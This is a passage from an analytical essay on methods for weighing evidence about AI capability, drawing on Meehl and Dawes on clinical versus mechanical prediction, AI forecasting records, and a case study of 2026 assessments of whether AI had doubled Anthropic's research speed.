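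Trials also miss some effects. In the 2025 trial, the developers had to define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. This stopped them from appearing more productive by splitting tasks or writing longer code, but it also excluded any benefit from work they would take on only with AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes other weaknesses. People in the group without AI may use it secretly, and a developer may update the model during the trial. Participants may be unusually good with AI, or the tasks may be too short and artificial. The guidelines therefore treat each trial as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and tools. They also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. If the 2025 trial's interval of 2 to 39 percent is a 95 percent interval, its p-value is about 0.03, so the slowdown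 would not meet this threshold.

Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because someone still has to do the work without it. They usually measure individuals, but if programmers write code twice as fast and their colleagues can't review it any faster, the company may gain very little. Someone assessing research speed would also need evidence about how the organisation works.

### Meehl's question

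In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how people should combine evidence to make a prediction. They can weigh it in their heads (clinical judgement) or use a fixed procedure such as a formula (mechanical prediction).

Such comparisons predate Meehl's book. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting which parolees would succeed but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

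Having more information doesn't necessarily make human judges more accurate than a fixed rule. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' college grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies comparing human judgement with formulas. The studies concerned health and human behaviour, including diagnosis, success in training and parole violations. In an earlier summary, Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate when the standardised difference in accuracy was at least 0.1, which corresponds to 60 percent correct predictions against 50, or a correlation with the outcome of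 0.57 against 0.50. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the human judges were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64.

On average, mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate than human judgement. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies. The advantage is modest, and in many cases a careful expert would have done just as well. But most of the studies gave the human judges more information than the formula, and Grove and Meehl found that neither training nor experience made much difference. They count ties in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper.

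Formulas can use qualitative evidence too. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the researcher built a prediction scale from 30 items in patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them highly interpretive, and set the weights by judgement. The scale predicted the correct one of five outcome categories for about 81 percent of the 343 patients, compared with about 45 percent for the psychiatrists' overall predictions. The psychiatrists formed useful impressions but combined them badly. A panel assessing an AI model might likewise do better to rate separate features of the model's work and combine the ratings with a fixed rule.

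Many practitioners say they use both methods. Grove and Meehl reply that this avoids the question of what to do in a particular case. If the formula predicts success and the expert predicts failure, someone has to decide which prediction to act on.

### Why equal weights do so well

Even crude formulas often predict outcomes more accurately than experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with formulas whose weights were random, equal or fitted to past outcomes. All the weights had the right sign, and the indicators were first standardised. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four studies.

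| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

One reason is that different weights often give similar totals. If X and Y are standardised indicators with a correlation of r, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

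(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

The correlation between the scores before and after swapping the weights is 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated and 0.93 when r is 0.5, so the swap changes little. It falls to 0.50 when r is −0.5. Equal weights are therefore least safe when the indicators are negatively correlated, as the tests and the panel are for the two hypothetical models.

Averaging indicators also cancels some of their separate errors. Suppose four indicators each correlate 0.4 with the outcome and 0.3 with one another. Their plain average correlates 4 × 0.4 / √(4 + 12 × 0.3) = 0.58 with the outcome, compared with 0.4 for any one of them alone.

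Fitted weights also partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes says they may need 15 or 20 cases per indicator before they beat equal weights on new cases. Fitted weights did better in the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients for 11 test scores, while equal weights did better in the study of Illinois students, which had 90 students for 10 indicators. With 40 comparable AI models, an assessor could fit weights for two or three indicators at most.

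Human judges have trouble because they don't weigh information consistently from case to case. In all these studies, a formula that imitated the judges' average weighting did better than the judges. Dawes thinks people, and experts especially, are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". For example, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival.

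Someone still has to choose the indicators and know whether higher values are better, which may not be obvious for AI. A long response could be a sign of thorough work or of padding, and giving the indicators equal weights won't correct the error if an assessor gets the direction wrong.

### When judgement has the advantage

A person can notice a rare fact that settles a case. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on a certain night of the week, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. AI assessors also come across such facts, for instance when they find that a model had access to the answers.

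Assessors may override a formula too often because they treat too many facts as decisive. Suppose a yes-or-no formula is right in 80 percent of ordinary cases. An assessor overrides it in 20 cases, 5 because of a decisive fact and 15 because of a hunch that is no better than chance at spotting the formula's mistakes. The assessor is right in the 5 decisive cases and in about 3 of the others, for a total of 8. The formula would have been right in about 12 of the 20. Overriding it only in the 5 decisive cases would have given about 17 correct answers.

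Changing conditions also favour judgement, because a formula fitted to old cases may no longer work. This is a problem in frontier AI, where benchmarks become too easy and people change how they use the tools. In METR's second trial, for example, the arrival of coding agents undermined a design that had worked a few months earlier. But people who notice that a method has stopped working may still be unable to guess the right answer without it.

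A lack of outcome data is the weakest reason to prefer judgement to a fixed rule. For broad claims about AI, the data is indeed missing. Nobody has a list of past models with their true general capability, so a rule's weights can't be fitted to outcomes. But experts also need outcomes to learn from their mistakes, and Cooke's method of weighting experts needs questions with known answers. Without outcome data, an assessor can still use a rule that gives the indicators equal weights.

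Dawes describes how Denver chose a new police bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers first agreed that it should stop attackers, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria without deciding which bullet was best. Weighting the criteria equally, the researchers found a bullet that beat the existing one at both stopping attackers and avoiding injury, and the city adopted it. No outcome data showed that the weights were right, but everyone could see what the choice depended on.

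Narrower claims about AI can often be checked against outcomes, such as the time engineers spend fixing a model's code. Once a company has recorded a few hundred cases, it could test whether its experts or a simple rule better predicts these outcomes. Studies of parole boards and hospitals give reason to expect the rule to do well, though none of them involved AI models.

### The record of AI forecasts

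Forecasts provide a more direct test of judgement about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

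| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
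| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made several of these forecasts for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel's median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

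Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, however, found that median forecasts were mostly close to the results. Forecasters predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7 percent, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, the hacking benchmark. People may forecast reasonably well over a single year but less well over longer periods.

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions on AI and other subjects, such as climate change and pandemics. However, participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters often start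 from how often similar events have happened before, which may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

Earlier forecasts may have overestimated AI progress rather than underestimated it. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of this. An assessor therefore shouldn't just add a fixed amount to every expert forecast.

Simply extending the faster trend in AI progress that began in 2024 would have been more accurate than Todd's early forecasts. Todd wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between it and the old one. But using this simple rule meant choosing which trend to extend, and nobody could be sure of that choice at the time.

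Fixed rules also no longer have to be simple. Grove and Meehl count any computer program as mechanical if others can reproduce its predictions exactly. A language model with fixed settings could meet that definition while reading interview transcripts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that an AI system now outranks superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. It would be worth testing whether such systems can combine mixed evidence about AI capability, preferably on claims that people can check later.

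### Do company leaders know something others don't?

One explanation for the leaders' record is that they see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to train next. If this explanation is right, informal inside knowledge deserves some weight even when nobody can turn it into a benchmark score. As a rough adjustment, Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

Selection could produce the same record without any special knowledge. People who expect fast progress are more likely to start or run an AI company, and they have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. In a period of fast progress, anyone who always predicts fast progress will look well informed. The questions also aren't independent, so the 18 months may count as only a few separate tests.

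Unlike superforecasters, leaders can also influence the outcome, by directing their company's research at a benchmark or deciding when to release a product. The scores cover only claims whose dates have passed. Murphy and colleagues note that most experts predicted much slower progress than the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence implied, and those warnings may prove less accurate than the leaders' nearer predictions.

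The developers in the 2025 trial also had inside knowledge, because they were judging their own work, but they still misjudged how AI affected it. They were estimating a difference that no one could observe without a trial, whereas the leaders were predicting things that everyone could later observe, such as a test score. An employee's claim that an unreleased model has finished a particular project is therefore more reliable than a claim that the model has doubled the company's speed.

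An outside evaluator could separate knowledge from optimism by privately collecting leaders' probability forecasts and giving a group of outsiders the same internal test results the leaders have. If the outsiders forecast equally well, the leaders' advantage came from the data, and others with access to the data could match it. The forecasts should include cases where a project fails or a new model disappoints, because a habitual optimist would get those wrong.

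## How the choice of method changed the verdict on Anthropic's research speed in 2026

Throughout 2026, Anthropic and outside evaluators tried to establish whether AI was greatly speeding up the company's AI research. They had benchmark scores, staff surveys, interviews and counts of code. Their verdicts differed partly because they gave these kinds of evidence different roles.

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.) Faster progress also leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

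### A survey of 16 employees

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its models had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer they could choose was "below 50%". Five initially chose a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them again.

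An employee who put the chance at 2 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low. Following up is a sensible way to find out whether people misread a question, but Anthropic did this only with the five whose answers were worrying. Some of the other 11 may have misread it too, and correcting errors in only one direction makes the result look more reassuring than it should.

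METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, though this error matters little by itself because it only reduces the number of answers from 16 to 15.

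A more serious criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate it. An employee could correctly answer that the model can't replace a researcher while getting twice as much done with its help. The survey therefore didn't measure what the threshold was about, and a larger sample wouldn't have fixed that.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is some evidence because many people were using the model, and at least some of them would probably have noticed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had relied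 substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### Fourfold productivity and eightfold code

Employees' estimates of their own productivity were already high and kept rising. *wunan's shortform* discusses an earlier system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. By March 2026, the median in Anthropic's survey was 4. Anthropic wrote that it took this result seriously and that the result was consistent with its own experience of the model.

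Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold figure. Taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would do just as well without any AI assistance if its technical employees worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The article calls this very unlikely. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may be thinking only of coding, or counting work that wouldn't have been worth doing without AI.

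Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the uplift from what employees produced. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021–2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. To estimate by how much, Kwa used a standard economic model in which research requires both code and other work. If code output rises by a factor M and the output of other work stays the same, the uplift is

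U = M^β,

where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83.

This formula makes a specific assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Kwa relaxed that assumption and found that U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of alternatives. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and coding about 4.8 times as fast is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to 8.

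The result depends much more on β, which Kwa set at 0.5 after asking colleagues what seemed reasonable. The formula gives 1.9 with β = 0.3 and 4.3 with β = 0.7. The formula also treats all code as equally useful. When Kwa allowed for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial of developers, the range becomes 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

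A researcher uplift of 2.5 speeds up research by less than 2.5 times, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.5 then raises research speed by a factor of 1.7, and doubling it takes an uplift of about 3.5. This would partly explain how Anthropic could write in April that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling while its employees reported a median gain of 4. But under the formula, a gain of 4 would still raise research speed by a factor of 2.1, so either employees were overestimating or the formula gives labour too much weight.

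### Mythos Preview and the AECI trend

Anthropic can also look for acceleration in the AECI, its own version of the ECI, by fitting a line to its best models' scores by date and seeing whether newer models score above it. *over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's figures. The line through Opus 4.6 was fitted to eight models and rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or five extra months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

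A single model above the line could be a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic attributed the rise to human research advances. It also lists reasons for caution: most benchmarks were too easy for the model, a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change its score, and few models and tests connected Anthropic's internal data to the public data.

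The AECI also lags behind changes in research speed, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it. If employees start using a much better model in April, the AECI will show the effect only once the models they build with it are finished. Surveys and interviews don't have this delay, so they are worth collecting as an early sign of acceleration, even though they are poor evidence of its size.

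### The August report and a speedup of 1.97

By August, Anthropic had gone from describing its research speedup as "well short of" a doubling to describing it as not yet a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's products, and that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with disclosing a lot of information that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

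METR also saw a private version of the report and derived a speedup of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

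Since 1.97 is less than 2, Anthropic's public wording was literally correct. But readers who learn only that the speedup is below 2 could imagine 1.3, which would lead them to different conclusions than 1.97 would. No estimate of research speed is accurate to 2 percent. If this one had a standard error of 0.2, for example, there would be a 44 percent chance that the true speedup was above 2. Anthropic could have published a range without revealing much about how it does research.

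The August report also covered an internal model, which METR calls Model 2. Anthropic described it as noticeably better, although its AECI was only about 1.5 points higher. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, that is about six weeks of progress. People may have noticed an improvement that the benchmarks don't measure, or they may have judged the model better because they expected a new model to be. A blind comparison, in which employees use both models without knowing which is which, could distinguish between these explanations.

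An assessor who scores qualitative evidence would have to decide how many AECI points "noticeably better" is worth. One who treats the phrase as an interpretive bound could conclude only that the AECI may understate the improvement. This one description is too little evidence for either treatment, but together with similar cases it could show that the index has become less sensitive at the top of its range.

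### METR's estimate for October

METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

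The interval doesn't account for every choice in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results under other assumptions. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines.

| How the analyst fits the trend | Recent growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 |
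| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, without them | 1.7 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's range across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, starting the new trend ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

Only people with access to unreleased models could see the rise from 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. dprkay thinks that a jump alone cannot explain the unreleased models, but that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration fits them quite well. In that case, growth was about 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times.

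Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first could account for a large difference. In dprkay's charts, the AECI has recently grown by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times an earlier rate of about 15. If the true earlier rate was 21, recent growth is only 1.4 times as fast.

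All these ratios also depend on the ECI's convention for spacing its scale. If each recent point represented only three quarters as much progress as an earlier one, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.4.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This range also reflects doubts about what the AECI measures. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further and the AECI had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

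METR did not use a formula to derive this range from the AECI and the other evidence. Most project staff agreed with the range, though some disagreements remained. Before seeing the internal evidence, they had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research usually has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Their change of mind is some evidence that what they saw was persuasive, but outsiders can't tell how much the AECI contributed to that change.

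### What the staff polls added

In informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, as Infobae explains, employees had put little effort into their answers, and individual productivity gains aren't the same as the whole company moving faster.

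Greenblatt's formula shows how far the polls were from METR's estimate. A true uplift of 12 would make research 3.9 times as fast, even with no growth in computing power. For research to be only twice as fast, employees would have to be overstating their uplift by a factor of about 3.4. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, so a similar error wouldn't explain the whole difference. The formula may be wrong, or the polls may have measured something other than the value of employees' work.

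The polls can still show change over time if the same people answer the same question and use the same standard each time. A rise from 6 to 12 suggests that they found the newer model more useful, though not necessarily twice as useful. In informal polls, different people may answer each time, and enthusiasts may be more likely to reply.

METR has since tested a way to measure such gains without asking people to estimate them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Everyone used AI, which avoided the difficulty of recruiting people to work without it.

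The speedup of 1.8 is a gain over an earlier AI model, so it can't be compared directly with METR's estimate that progress has doubled. If the speedup applied to all of a researcher's work, Greenblatt's formula would give a 38 percent increase in research speed. But making a script faster has a clear measure of success, and AI probably helps more with this than with choosing which experiment to run.

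### Why progress sped up, and what Anthropic redacted

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and research breakthroughs as possible triggers, but says they can't explain why the faster pace has lasted.

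The interviews mattered most for this part of the assessment because the AECI can show that progress sped up, but not why. Employees told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and had made few fully autonomous contributions. They didn't all agree on what caused the speedup. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the public report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

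Another researcher's preferred explanation for the speedup appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can tell that someone inside the company attributes the speedup to something other than AI, but they can't tell what that factor is or whether METR had good reasons to give it less weight.

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. thezvi reports that the full version was about 100 pages long and that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration.

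Outsiders could still partly check the benchmark estimate. For example, dprkay redrew the chart and found ratios of 1.6 to 1.7 instead of 1.9. Outsiders could not do the same for the 80 percent figure, so a reader who doubts it can't work out how it would change if a hiring wave, for instance, had mattered more than METR thought.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that an exact account of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic also planned to publish its own analysis,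 including where it stands in relation to its safety policy.

A detailed explanation of why research sped up could give competitors a roadmap, so the argument for withholding it is reasonable. That argument is weaker for evidence that would show only how strong an explanation is, such as how many interviewees put AI first. McCandlish's agreement with METR adds little independent support, since both had seen the same internal data. A second evaluator with the same access could estimate AI's share separately and publish only the number. An estimate of 40 percent, for example, would show readers that the evidence allows very different conclusions, without Anthropic having to reveal any of its methods.

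### Four verdicts from the same evidence

Assessors who accepted the same facts about the October evidence would still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold if each applied a different one of the four approaches.

An assessor building a mixed index would first use Greenblatt's formula to convert the polls' 12 into a research speed of 3.9. The weighted geometric mean suits ratios like these, because they have a true zero. With a weight of w on the polls, the index is

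1.9^(1 − w) × 3.9^w.

The index passes 2 once the polls' weight, w, is above about 7 percent. Starting from the figure of 1.4 for all developers, the polls would need a weight of about 35 percent. Starting from 1.9 and using the raw 12, they would need only 3 percent. Near a threshold, a small weight on extreme but unreliable evidence can therefore decide the verdict, and the index would not show this.

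An assessor who uses a numerical index with interpretive bounds reports 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The threshold lies inside the interval, so the index doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The interviews limit the conclusion further, because they don't rule out causes other than AI. This is the most cautious reading, but a company that acts only once a crossing is established could go months without acting.

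An assessor who prefers probabilities would ask how likely it is that the pace has at least doubled. If the median estimate is 1.9 and the upper part of the interval follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability is about 40 percent. METR's overall estimate of about 2 would put it near 50 percent. The polls would hardly change these probabilities, since employees would probably report large gains whether the pace had risen by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5.

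The probability is much lower if the question is whether AI alone has doubled the pace. Suppose the pace is twice the earlier rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI makes research 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. For AI to double the pace, the total would have to be about 2.7 times the earlier rate. If METR's range from 1.3 to 3 covers 80 or 90 percent of the probability on each side of its central estimate, the chance of this is between 12 and 18 percent. The chance may be higher, because the earlier rate already included some help from AI and the 80 percent share is uncertain.

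Anthropic's statements have been closer to this narrower question. In April it referred to a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and in August it compared the pace with what it would be without AI. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read both the assessment and Anthropic's policy, still concluded that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". People can therefore agree that progress has doubled and still disagree about whether the threshold applies.

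With separate scales, the result depends on which ones count and how the assessor combines them. The AECI's growth of 1.9 is just below a threshold of 2. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any measured area. If every scale must pass, Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold. If one is enough and self-reports are among the scales, it crossed the threshold when heavy users' median first reached 2, long before October. A warning that early would be of little use in deciding when to add safeguards.

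| Approach | Verdict for October |
|---|---|
| Mixed index | crossed if the converted polls have a weight above about 7% |
| Numerical index with bounds | undecided, since the interval includes 2 |
| Probability that the pace has doubled | about 40 to 50% |
| Probability that AI alone has doubled it | about 12 to 18%, on the assumptions above |
| Separate scales, all must pass | not crossed |
| Separate scales, one is enough | crossed if self-reports count |

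A company that can choose among these methods after seeing the results has a lot of discretion. In October, Anthropic could have defended either verdict without misstating any evidence, and crossing the threshold would have committed it to costly security measures. Anthropic could reduce this discretion by deciding in advance which models to include, which period to compare with, whether the threshold refers to all progress or only to AI's contribution, and whether a point estimate or a probability triggers action.

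If waiting too long would be k times as harmful as acting too early, the company should act when the probability of a crossing is above 1/(1 + k). At a probability of 50 percent, it should act if waiting too long would be the more harmful error. At 15 percent, it should act only if waiting too long would be more than about 5.7 times as harmful. A ratio of 6 or more doesn't seem far-fetched, because a stolen model can't be recovered, while better security is useful even if the threshold turns out to be some months away.
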